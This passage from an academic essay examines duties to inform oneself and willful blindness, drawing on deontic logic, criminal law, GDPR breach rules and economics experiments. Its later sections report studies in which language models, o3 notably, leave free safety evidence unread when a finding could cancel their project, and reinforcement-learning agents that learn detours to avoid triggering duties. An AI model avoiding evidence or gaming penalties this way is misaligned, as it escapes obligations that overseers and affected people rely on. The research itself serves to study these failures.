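Rules based only on the best outcomes don't produce this duty. Under Pacuit and colleagues' rule, Uma has to check only if she knows that all the best continuations contain a check. If Sam is well, the best continuation is the one in which she saves herself the trouble of checking. She can't rule out that he is well, so she has no duty to check. Grossi and colleagues' rule gives a worse result. Of all the worlds she can't rule out, the best is the one where Sam is well and she doesn't check, so she ought *not* to check.

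The default duty, which depends on justified belief, also fails. When the chance of illness is only one in ten, Sam is well in the most plausible histories, and in the best of those Uma stays in her chair. Raising the loss from 100 to a million would not change the result under any of these rules, because they use only the order of the outcomes. Justified belief is a good trigger for treating Sam when the signs point to illness, but a duty to find out has to cover dangers that are unlikely but serious.

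*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* attributes such failures to deontic logicians' decision to study "ought" separately from belief, action and causation. It argues that confirming that somebody ought to do A given C requires knowing how likely the outcomes are as well as how desirable they are. A logic that bases oughts on expected value, like the belief-based stit logic, includes both probability and desirability.

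The test also explains why Uma needn't ring all her neighbours every evening. If there is a 1% chance that a given neighbour is ill, a call has a burden of 2 and an expected benefit of 1. When Ann comes running up the path, the chance might rise to 50%. Opening the door then has an expected benefit of 50, and Uma only has to get up.

Uma may be able to manipulate the test, though, depending on how the drafter words it. If she wouldn't help Sam anyway, a check adds 2 to the expected loss and saves nothing, so the total is 12 instead of 10 and she has no duty to check. To keep her unwillingness from excusing her, the drafter should calculate the loss as if she would respond properly. The drafter should also use the chance of illness that the evidence supports rather than Uma's own estimate, because otherwise an overly optimistic doctor would have no duty to check. That evidence should include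 what she would have seen if she had left the curtains open as she normally does.

Sometimes it is better to respond at once than to check first. Suppose taking medicine to Sam takes 1 unit of effort, and the medicine does no harm if he is healthy. Checking first takes 2 units, plus 1 more in the one case out of ten where he needs the medicine, for an average of 2.1.

### Smith's objection

Expected loss includes Sam's suffering whether or not Uma has a duty to prevent it. A theory that counts only duties has more trouble explaining why she should find out about him. Smith (2014) argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that this is a fatal flaw in subjective deontological theories, such as those of H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, which base people's duties on what they believe about their options.

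The argument depends on two cases from Swenson's *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016). In one, Claire, a manager, has to lay off one of two employees. The most just course is to lay off the one she believes to be less productive. If she doesn't know which that is, the second-best course is to lay off Max, the more recent hire. Claire knows she could find out and would then act on what she found. It seems obvious that she should find out.

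A subjective theory can't imply that Claire ought to lay off the less productive employee whether or not she looks, because she has that duty only once she has a belief about who it is. The theory could instead imply that looking would give her a weightier duty, which she would then fulfil. But people don't generally have to take on weightier duties. Devon can promise to look after Kate's cat or Fred's goldfish, and if he declines either request, the owner will find someone equally good. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, yet Devon has no reason to choose that promise over the other. Smith concludes that keeping a promise has no positive value as such, and neither does fulfilling a duty that people create by learning something. Claire then scores zero whether she looks or not, so the theory gives her no reason to look.

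This extends Chappell's point about promises to every duty that is triggered by a belief. In the three-world model, it ranks *avoid* equal to *respond* for all such duties, so Uma is permitted to leave the door shut.

Swenson accepts what Smith says about Devon but not about Claire. It is regrettable if Claire lays off Max because she never looked, but not if Devon looks after the goldfish. Swenson explains the difference with "deontic ideals", which specify what a kind of duty would require if nothing stood in the way. The ideal for promises is to keep all the promises one has made, and Devon achieves it with either pet. The ideal for layoffs is to lay off the employee one believes to be least productive, and Claire can achieve it only by looking. An act that comes closer to the ideal has more value, other things being equal.

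Other things aren't equal for Daisy, whose daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy researches clinics, she will find that the best one is far away, and taking her daughter there will mean breaking a promise to give a lecture. If she does no research, she can use the local clinic and keep her promise. Each course achieves one ideal and misses another, so Swenson adds that the more significant ideal takes priority, and Daisy ought to do the research.

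Swenson expects suitable principles to exist for every case, because an agent's clear duty to inquire is itself evidence for values that produce that duty. This may protect the theory from Smith's objection, but a drafter usually wants to know whether there is a duty to inquire at all. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) replies to Smith by using decision theory to measure the moral importance of information, and argues that this compares favourably with Swenson's approach. It is more useful for drafting, since it can calculate how much a particular check matters. The drafter only has to count Sam's untreated illness as the loss, rather than an unfulfilled duty, so that Uma can't reduce the loss by having fewer duties.

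### Checking whether to check

Only a limited number of inquiries can be worth making before Uma applies the test. She might object that she must first find out how likely Sam is to be ill, and before that whether finding out is worth the trouble, and so on without end. But ringing Sam at once limits her expected loss to 2, and nothing she learns beforehand can bring it below zero, so all her preliminary inquiries together can't reduce it by more than 2. If each inquiry adds at least 0.5 to her loss, no more than three can be worth making.

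Often there is no duty to find out. Suppose Uma thinks the chance of illness is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, and she could learn which by reading Sam's notes. Reading them counts as a loss of 1, and ringing him as a loss of 2. If the notes showed 19%, she would ring him. If they showed 1%, she wouldn't, and her expected loss from illness would be 1. The average of 2 and 1 is 1.5, and adding the loss from reading the notes brings the total to 2.5. Ringing him without reading them has a loss of only 2, so she should just ring him.

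A regress that is harder to stop concerns ignorance of the duty itself. Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends the principle that an act is obligatory only if the agent can know that it is. Suppose an heir fears that a will requires a donation to charity, and burns it unread. Sider accepts that the heir then has no duty to donate. But while the will still existed, the heir could have read it, and so had a duty to donate at that time, as well as a duty not to burn the will. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* objects that people who owe the donation out of respect for their parents can't cancel that duty by keeping themselves ignorant of it.

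Roy Sorensen objects that the heir can use the same method again by staying ignorant of the duty not to burn the will. *Proto Regress Argument Schemas* (2010) explains that closing this loophole takes a higher duty to learn whether one has such duties, and the heir can stay ignorant of that one too. Sider replies that every step needs a new story in which the heir does something further, and that this further act is also wrong, though he has no idea what the tenth story would look like.

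Jan Willem Wieland worried that someone might evade the whole series at once by avoiding moral philosophy. He proposed a duty that forbids people to make either the original duty or the new duty itself unknowable. Bruno (2024), in *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?*, replies that a duty doesn't become known by referring to itself, and that few people outside this narrow debate would think of it.

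Bruno's own, simpler answer is that people who avoid information to escape a duty must have suspected that there might be one. Terry, for example, stops following a pop singer who has become an activist, because he would rather not hear which of his habits are wrong. The next day the singer reveals that a brand of trainers is made with child labour, and a week later Terry buys a pair. Although he had no way of knowing about the trainers, he could have known that he was taking a moral risk, like someone who throws a lit firework into a subway entrance without looking. The regress therefore stops at its first step. It could continue only for a person who sees nothing wrong in taking moral risks, and Bruno suspects that such a person cannot be blamed in the ordinary way.

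This is convincing for Uma at her window, because her reason for not answering the door is also her reason to answer it. It doesn't apply to a doctor who draws the curtains every evening out of habit and never suspects anything. If her duty to find out is "when there are signs of illness, check", it also has an avoidable trigger, because she never sees the signs with the curtains drawn.

The drafter can close this gap by making the time of day the trigger. Agents in the model of Pacuit and colleagues always know what time it is. Nobody can stop eight o'clock from coming, and the hospital can ring a bell for nurses who might overlook it. A nurse therefore can't use ignorance to avoid a duty such as "Read Mary's monitor at eight, at ten and at midnight".

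Expected loss can also settle how often to check. Let *c* be the cost of a check, λ the expected number of heart attacks per hour, *D* the loss for each hour that one goes unnoticed, and *T* the number of hours between checks. If heart attacks are rare, each goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the expected loss per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*DT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*D*). Suppose a check costs 2, Mary has one heart attack per hundred hours, and each hour of delay costs 100. The nurse should then check every two hours, for an expected loss of 2 per hour. Checking every hour, or every four hours, raises this to 2.5. An automatic reading that costs 0.02 would be worth taking every twelve minutes.

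## Telling willful blindness from innocent ignorance

Even with a duty to find out, a disciplinary board will still meet doctors who didn't know. Uma and Otto are two such doctors, each with an ill neighbour. Uma saw Ann running up the path and left the door shut. Otto was reading in his study, and nobody came. A duty triggered by knowledge binds neither doctor, and a duty triggered by the facts binds both, so the board needs another way to tell them apart.

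Criminal courts have the same problem, because many statutes punish only people who act "knowingly". Since the nineteenth century, courts have addressed it with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

### The legal tests

In a bar in northern Mexico, Charles Jewell agreed to drive a car over the border for $100. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell had noticed the compartment but not looked inside, and he testified that he didn't know about the drugs. Browning (1976) wrote in *United States v. Jewell* that the jury could have concluded that he was lying, or that he was telling the truth but had avoided finding out so that he would not be responsible if customs stopped him.

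The trial judge told the jury to convict even in the second case if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. Browning argued that if only positive knowledge counted, drug couriers would make sure they never had it and could then truthfully deny it in court.

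Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenting judges, objected that deliberately avoiding the truth is innocent unless one has reason to suspect what the truth is. A child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico does nothing wrong if he decides to take it home without learning what is inside. Kennedy preferred the rule in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute proposed in 1962. Under that rule, which doesn't mention avoidance, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

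The current federal test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), requires that a person both suspect a fact and avoid learning it. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with deep fryers. In Hong Kong, Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB. The fryer sold there had no American patent markings, and Pentalpha copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check that it could sell its fryer in the United States, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryer.

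SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent. The Court held that this requires knowledge of the infringement, but that willful blindness will do instead if the defendant

1. believes that there is a high probability that the fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The appeals court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court found this too weak, because a known risk can be small and indifference takes no effort. It still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, whose president was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack American markings. The Court could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the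 Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for knowledge, and that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

Two more doctors, besides Uma and Otto, show how the tests differ. Petra switches off her phone every evening to avoid hearing about anyone's troubles, but she has no particular reason to think anyone is ill. Ned hears Sam groaning through the wall and is nearly certain that Sam is ill. He stays in his chair, but he does nothing to avoid confirming it.

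| Does the doctor count as knowing? | Uma | Petra | Ned | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in *Jewell* | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model Penal Code | yes | no | yes | no |
| *Global-Tech* | yes | no | no | no |

Ned's "no" in the last row may not clear him, since a court could find that he simply knew. All three tests give the right answers for Uma and Otto, but Uma's "yes" depends on two details.

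She left a door shut, which is an omission, but *Global-Tech* refers to deliberate actions. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth", and excludes mere carelessness or foolishness. In a nonprecedential ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) accepted that a jury could reasonably find a man's failure to ask questions to be deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload cargo from a boat, then driven him for hours to a deserted beach at midnight. A witness testified that talk of unloading marijuana was audible in the van.

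The other detail is how sure Uma was. The courts haven't specified a number for "high probability". If the sight of Ann running made illness only as likely as not, Uma's belief may fall short of that standard, even though a check was worth doing at far lower odds. The *Global-Tech* test is for deciding whom to treat like a person who knew, so a board that used it to decide when a doctor has to look would excuse too much.

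### Whether willful blindness is as bad as knowledge

Browning justified the doctrine on the ground that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are "equally culpable". Douglas Husak and Craig Callender rejected this as a generalisation in 1994, since some people who choose ignorance are less to blame than people who do the same thing knowingly. They also argued that equal blame would not be enough to justify the doctrine. Under the principle of legality, courts may punish only what a statute forbids, and a statute that forbids knowing possession does not forbid something else that is just as bad.

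Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented again in *Global-Tech* and cited their article. He thought it was an open question whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is morally as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. The answer may depend on the lawyer's reasons for staying ignorant, and Kennedy wanted to leave the question to the legislature.

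Alexander Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) defends a narrower claim. People who stay ignorant on purpose do two things wrong, because they take a risk with other people's interests and also breach a duty to inform themselves. They are as culpable as people who know when

blame for the risk + blame for not finding out ≥ blame for acting knowingly.

If a person's breach of the duty to inform themselves is minor, their total culpability is too low to justify the law treating them as knowing.

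This seems closer to the truth than Browning's blanket claim, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose Uma leaves the door shut because she knows she will get dressed and go once Ann asks. A colleague in the same position leaves it shut to save herself the trouble of refusing. Both take the same risk with Sam and breach the same duty to find out. Yet Uma would have helped if she had known, and that makes her at least a little better than a doctor who hears Ann out and goes back to bed. It's hard to say the same for her colleague, who would have refused.

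This distinction matters much less to a drafter than to a criminal court. In *Jewell*, treating ignorance as knowledge sent a man to prison. In a conditional duty, treating Uma's ignorance as knowledge makes the trigger true, so Sam has a claim to help while help is still possible. That claim doesn't depend on whether Uma is as wicked as someone who knew, so the code can treat her as knowing in setting out what she owes Sam, and set the penalty separately.

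People's intuitions about blame don't offer much guidance here. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap (2026)* describes an experiment in which language models and people judged patients whose behaviour had put their own health at risk. The models blamed patients who knew of the risk and patients who could easily have learned of it about equally, and blamed those without access to the information much less. The human respondents did not take access into account. But none of the patients had avoided the information, so the experiment is closer to Otto's case than to Uma's.

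### The test as a formula

The *Global-Tech* test combines a belief with an action, which makes it a natural candidate for stit logic. Let N be "Sam is ill at eight o'clock" and L "Uma learns tonight that Sam was ill at eight". Pr*ᵤ*(N) is the probability that Uma gives to N, and θ is the threshold for a high probability. As before, K*ᵤ* stands for what Uma knows, and [u: *p*] for "Uma sees to it that *p*". The obvious translation is

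Pr*ᵤ*(N) ≥ θ ∧ K*ᵤ*[u: ¬L].

On this reading, Uma thinks it highly probable that Sam is ill, and knowingly sees to it that she doesn't learn that he is. But the formula can never be true of somebody who doesn't already know:

1. Uma doesn't know that Sam is ill, so in some world that she can't rule out, he is well.
2. Nobody can learn something false, so in that world it is settled that she won't learn that he is ill.
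3. She can't see to something that is already settled, so [u: ¬L] is false in that world.
4. K*ᵤ*[u: ¬L] requires [u: ¬L] to be true in every world she can't rule out, so it is false.

The repair is the one that worked for the guard at the bank. Let W be "Uma learns tonight *whether* Sam was ill at eight". If opening the door would give her the answer either way, then leaving it shut prevents W in every world she can't rule out, and the test becomes

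Pr*ᵤ*(N) ≥ θ ∧ K*ᵤ*[u: ¬W].

In stit logic, staying in a chair is a choice, so the formula covers omissions. It does not hold for Otto, who has no reason to think that Sam is ill, or for Petra. Like all formulas of this kind, it does not cover steps that only make learning less likely, such as putting the phone in a drawer.

It goes too far in another direction. A doctor who sees Ann from the bath and stays there also knows that she is keeping herself from finding out, though all she wants is to finish her bath. To leave her out, the formula needs a further conjunct, I*ᵤ*¬W, for "Uma intends not to learn whether Sam was ill". This is the "conscious purpose" of the *Jewell* instruction. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, provide the operators for belief and intention that the full test needs. (The doctor in the bath may still have breached a duty to check.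 She just isn't willfully blind.)

The Model Penal Code's exception for people who actually believe that the fact doesn't exist adds the condition ¬B*ᵤ*¬N. Its effect depends on how the logic defines belief. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* bases its belief operators on probability measures. If believing something means thinking it more likely than not, anyone who gives N a high probability cannot also believe ¬N, and the exception never applies. Kennedy plainly had a different notion of belief in mind when he wrote that one can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none. A drafter who wants to keep the exception needs a definition of belief that doesn't rest on probability alone.

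Jan Broersen takes a different approach in his logic of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that most crimes require. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009, the submitted version of a 2011 article) has acts take effect at the next moment and treats each mode of guilt as a duty with its own condition for violation. Let F be "Sam isn't left ill and without help", and let [u next: F] mean that Uma's choice guarantees F at the next moment, whether or not F was already settled.

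| Mode | Uma is in violation when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| recklessly | ¬K*ᵤ*[u next: F] | she doesn't know that her choice guarantees F |
| in between | K*ᵤ*¬[u next: F] | she knows that her choice doesn't guarantee F |
| knowingly | K*ᵤ*[u next: ¬F] | she knows that her choice guarantees that F is false |

Suppose nobody else can help Sam. A doctor who hears Ann out and goes back to bed is in violation in all three modes. Uma, behind her door, is in violation only in the first. For all she knows, Sam is well, in which case F holds whatever she does, so she doesn't know that she is failing him. The same is true of Otto, who doesn't know that Sam is well either. Uma and Otto both violate the duty against recklessness and neither of the other two duties.

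The logic can't separate willful blindness from innocent ignorance because it has no degrees of belief and no operator for intention, which Broersen left for later work. Broersen found that the formulas produced a mode between "recklessly" and "knowingly" that American law doesn't list, and suggested that the legal classification could be much finer. Willful blindness also belongs between those two modes, since the Supreme Court places it above recklessness, but expressing it in the logic requires the additional operators.

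Ignorance is an even stronger excuse under Broersen's account of voluntary action, which requires agents to know what they are doing. Under this account, a train passenger who infects the person in the next seat without knowing about the disease has committed no guilty act. The account would also clear a passenger who felt feverish and threw away a test kit unopened, unless the drafter adds the blindness formula as an alternative to knowledge.

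Someone still has to prove that the ignorance was intentional. For companies that rely on AI systems, *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes looking for technical decisions that make sense only as ways to avoid knowledge, such as deliberately skipping a simple calibration check that would have exposed a model's flaws. If a firm instructs its staff not to run an available test and turns out to have processed payments for people under sanctions, the fact that the test was available is evidence against the firm.

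### When a company is "aware" of a data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, contains a duty with the same weakness as Uma's. A controller, an organisation that decides how to use personal data, has to notify the authorities of a data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it. A company that never looks at its server logs might therefore never have to notify anyone.

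Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2022), devote a section to when a controller becomes aware. They reduce the gain from not looking in several ways:

- **A lower standard than knowledge.** A controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, as the EDPB puts it. It can't wait for proof.
- **A duty to be able to find out.** The controller must have technical and organisational measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. This duty has no trigger that depends on awareness.
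- **A limit on investigations.** The controller may investigate briefly to establish whether there was a breach, and doesn't yet count as aware while it does so.
- **Notification in phases.** A controller that lacks some of the facts after 72 hours can send what it has and add the rest later, according to the EDPB. It gains no time by leaving the details unexamined.

Suppose a technician notices strange logins on Tuesday at nine and by Wednesday at nine is reasonably certain that somebody has copied customer data. The notification deadline is then Saturday at nine. If the technician had ignored the logins, the company would not have become aware on Wednesday, and the 72-hour notification period would not have started. But the company would have violated its duty to have working detection if the technician's inaction reflects how the company is run. The GDPR caps fines for this violation and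 for missing the notification deadline at the same amount, €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the company can't count on a smaller fine.

It is still unclear whose awareness counts. Rasle's reply to the Board's consultation, *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2022), reported that employees in some companies deliberately delay telling senior management because they mistakenly believe the 72 hours won't start until they do. The draft said that staff should report breaches upwards, which suggested to Rasle that the clock starts when the first employee knows, but it didn't say so outright. On that reading, the deadline in the example would still be Saturday, even if the technician said nothing until the following Monday. A drafter should state the rule explicitly, for instance as "a company is aware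 when any of its employees is".

Outside contractors create a similar gap. Under the draft, a controller becomes aware when the contractor that processes its data informs it. Rasle complained that this leaves the controller dependent on the contractor, which may misjudge or disguise the incident. A contractor's silence postpones the controller's duty, so the contractor needs its own duty to report, with a deadline the controller can enforce.

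### People who choose not to know

The legal tests are based on the assumption that people sometimes avoid facts to escape what would follow from them. Experimental economists have tested this assumption with money. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had participants choose between two options that paid both them and another person. In the basic version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74%) gave up a dollar and took B.

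In a second version, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but the other person's payments were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A paid the other person $5 and B only $1. The chooser could click a button to find out for free. Of 32 choosers, 14 (44%) didn't click. The original payments applied for 16 of the 32, and only six of those choosers (38%) took B.

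The experimenters assigned people to the two versions at random, so hiding the payments probably caused the drop from 74% to 38%, although the groups were small. Looking took only a click, which rules out the usual innocent explanation that finding out takes too much effort. But the experiment can't show why any particular person didn't click. Some may have wanted an excuse for taking the $6, and others may have hurried on without thinking, since not clicking was the default.

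In 2023, Vu and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of the same game. On average, 40% of participants did not look at the hidden information, and hiding it lowered the share of generous choices by 15.6 percentage points.

To separate excuses from inattention, one can compare people who chose to look with people who received the information automatically. Those who chose to look were 7 points more generous. If the people who didn't look were simply not paying attention, looking would be unrelated to generosity and the two groups would behave alike, so the difference counts against inattention as the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that the people who didn't look wanted an excuse, because generous people also have more use for the information and so more reason to pay attention.

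The figures also bear on the dispute about culpability. If the people who looked would have made the same choices when simply told, the whole drop of 15.6 points comes from the 40% who didn't look. Since 15.6/40 is 39%, on that assumption roughly two in five of those who chose ignorance would have been generous if they had known, like the Uma who would have got dressed and gone. Most of the rest would have made the same choice either way. This is a rough estimate from averages over many experiments, but it gives Husak and Callender some support, since ignorance changed what many of these people did.

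People avoid requests as well as facts. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman (2017) worked with the Salvation Army, a charity that collects outside American shops before Christmas. Over four days they placed collectors at one or both of the main entrances to a supermarket near Boston. The collectors either just rang a bell or rang it and said "please give", and the researchers counted more than 17,000 passages through the doors.

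Asking raised the number of donors by more than half. But when a collector who asked stood at only one entrance, about a third of the shoppers who would otherwise have used it went another way. Few avoided a silent collector. These shoppers already knew that the charity wanted money, so they were avoiding the request rather than information, much like a passer-by who crosses the street before meeting a beggar.

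An advantage of this design is that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment and had to walk out of their way. But it counts people at doors without following individuals, so it can't identify who would have given if they couldn't avoid being asked. People who are afraid of giving in, hate saying no or are merely in a hurry all leave by the other door. The design also can't show a breach of duty, because giving to this charity is optional.

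### Language models with the same choice

Experimenters have begun to let language models choose whether to look at evidence before acting. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) cast four models as professionals deciding whether to launch an AI system, such as an assistant for emergency triage. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Before deciding, the model could inspect safety evidence. Tafveez varied the cost of inspection, the chance of a problem and its severity across 900 scenarios, and ran each scenario five times per model.

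When a named report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. The severity of past problems affected the inspection rate most. For example, o3 inspected the report in 15% of runs when past problems had been negligible and in 89% when they had been serious. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the rate by at most 21 percentage points.

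Skipping a check is not in itself evasion. If every problem would make the launch fail, a check is worth at most 150 points times the chance of a problem. At a 10% chance, that is at most 15 points, so a model that skips the check to save 60 points is making a sensible decision.

Another experiment is closer to Uma's case. It used 50 scenarios, including some that Tafveez had chosen because models had inspected less in them. It varied how burdensome it was to look and what would happen if the model found a problem. In one version, the model would have to fix any problem it found before the project could launch, which might delay or cancel the project.

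| Model | Free, no duty to fix | Free, duty to fix with possible cancellation | 60 points, no duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

When the prompt included the duty to fix problems but not the sentence about delay or cancellation, o3 inspected in 86% of runs and Sonnet in 96%. Tafveez concludes that the models avoid deductions and threats to their payoff rather than the duty that comes with knowing. This conclusion is fair for three of the models. With a 60-point deduction, adding the duty even made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often, perhaps because it made inspection look like part of the procedure.

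For o3 the conclusion is less convincing. Looking carried no penalty, and the project was at risk only because a model that found a problem would have to fix it. Uma likewise avoids her duty because it would make her get dressed and go out in the cold, not because she dislikes duties in the abstract. o3 is avoiding a trigger, in the sense that matters to a drafter, when it leaves evidence it could read without penalty unread in 60% of runs because the duty might put the project at risk.

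The design can't show whether o3 was willfully blind in the legal sense, which requires a purpose. A second model classified the reasons the models gave for their choices and found no strategic ignorance among the decisions to skip. But such reasons are weak evidence, because in selected cases, replacing vague background records with a possible report changed 48% to 80% of decisions, while only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned it.

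*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a setting in which an agent that doesn't look endangers another agent. Each agent has a set of options, one of which is unsafe, and only another agent can discover which. An agent that looks is charged a fee *k* and gives up a reward of 0.35 for a task of its own. In a version with a scripted partner, looking always helped the team, but the agent itself gained only if its share of the team's reward was greater than 0.35 + *k*.

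GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below this point and always looked when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 46% of the decisions where it lost by doing so, and Fable 5 in 98%. They all understood the payoffs, so their different rates reflect how willing each was to give up its own reward for the team. The rates measure selfishness but not willful blindness, because discovering the unsafe option created no duty for the agent, and an agent that didn't look gained only the fee and the time for its own task.

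The game of Dana, Weber and Kuang is a cleaner test, because looking is free and the only thing to gain from ignorance is an excuse. People may leave the payments hidden so that they can be selfish and still think well of themselves. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, registered a plan to give the game to language models, on the assumption that they have no such self-image to protect. If models leave the payments hidden as often as people do, self-image may not be needed to explain the behaviour, though models could also have picked up the habit from what people write.

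## How learning agents come to avoid triggers

A program trained by reinforcement learning can avoid a duty's trigger without representing the duty at all, whereas a language model that leaves evidence unread has at least seen the rule it may be escaping. The program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, which assigns an action to each state, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run.

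Q-learning, a common method, estimates a Q-value for every action in every state. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then acts as well as it can. Designers usually add duties by deducting reward for each violation.

### A robot that takes the long way round

Suppose a hospital robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery. On the direct route, it passes a patient, which triggers a duty to stop. Stopping reduces the reward by 4, and the designer deducts 20 if the robot drives on. Taking a detour on which it meets nobody reduces the reward by 1.

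| What the robot does | Total with a penalty of 20 | Total with a penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the corridor and stops | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 |
| Takes the corridor and drives on | 10 − 20 = −10 | −190 |
| Takes the detour | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |

The robot learns to take the detour, and raising the penalty to 200 doesn't change this. The Q-value of entering the corridor is the value of the robot's best action there, max(6, −10) = 6, so the penalty has no effect on it once the robot has learned to stop.

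No penalty for driving past the patient makes this robot stop. If the penalty is below 1, driving past is best, and if it is above 1, the detour is best. Compliance becomes best only if the detour costs more than 4, or if the designer adds a charge of more than 3 for taking it. A bonus for stopping has the same effect as this charge, but it has to be between 3 and 4. If the bonus is above 4, the robot gains from every stop, so it has a reason to look for patients.

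If a patient is in the corridor on a share *q* of trips and the robot can't tell in advance, the corridor is worth 10 − 4*q* on average, and the robot takes the detour when *q* is above ¼. It therefore avoids the corridors where it would most often have to stop, and does its duty only in the others.

Whether the detour is wrong depends on what the stop is for. If the robot must stop to avoid knocking people over, the detour protects the patient just as well. If it must stop to call a nurse for someone who has fallen, the detour leaves that person on the floor. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the robot learns the same route.

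### Paying for compliance

Rewarding compliance instead of punishing violations backfires with conditional duties, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) explain in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. A restraining bolt is an add-on that gives the agent extra reward whenever its history so far satisfies a logical formula. For a duty to do α if β, the formula is "always, if β then α", which is vacuously satisfied as long as β is false. The agent therefore earns the reward at every step where it has no duty. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

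In one of their examples, a merchant earns 50 for each resource gathered and 100 for each one sold at the market, but may not cut wood when at a tree. Let *r* be the reward per step for compliance, with future rewards discounted by 10% per step, a typical rate. The merchant will refrain from cutting wood only if *r* is above 103. But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits, making hopeless attempts to escape and collecting *r* each time. Finishing the journey is worth more than that only if *r* is below 60, so no value of *r* satisfies both conditions.

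Neufeld and colleagues therefore give no reward for compliance and only punish violations. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extend the method to agents that use neural networks. They encode the duty as its violation, "at some point β holds and α does not". An agent that keeps β false now gets no reward for it, so it has no reason to delay. But it also isn't punished, which is the hospital robot's situation.

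### When the agent might fail to respond

A heavier penalty can even cause avoidance if the agent may fail to respond properly. Suppose the robot's camera misses one patient in ten, and the robot then drives past and incurs the penalty. The corridor is then worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4. If the detour is worth 5, this robot takes the detour, while a robot with a perfect camera would use the corridor and stop, which is worth 6. With a penalty of 200, the corridor is worth −13.6, so staying at the charging station and delivering nothing would be better than using the corridor.

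Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case. If a self-driving car's designers rank avoiding collisions strictly above everything else, the car stays in the garage, because every journey carries some risk of a collision. Neufeld and colleagues therefore score policies by a weighted sum instead of a strict ranking, so that a large improvement on a minor rule can outweigh a slight loss on a major one. They then search for the penalties that produce the best score.

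In one Pac-Man test, the more important rule required the player to eat a ghost early in the game, and the less important rule allowed it to eat only blue ghosts. Moving closer to a strict ordering of the two rules improved compliance with the first only marginally and made compliance with the second much worse.

With weighting, the car leaves the garage because the journey now has some weight. The robot still takes the detour instead of the corridor, because the weights apply to violations and the detour involves none.

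### Fewest violations first

Earlier work usually gave avoiding violations strict priority over earning reward. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, calls the method norm-guided reinforcement learning. At each training step, a theorem prover for deontic logic checks whether the agent's action is forbidden, and the agent gets a penalty if it is. The agent learns separate Q-values for penalties and ordinary reward. In one version, it keeps only the actions with the smallest expected penalty and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

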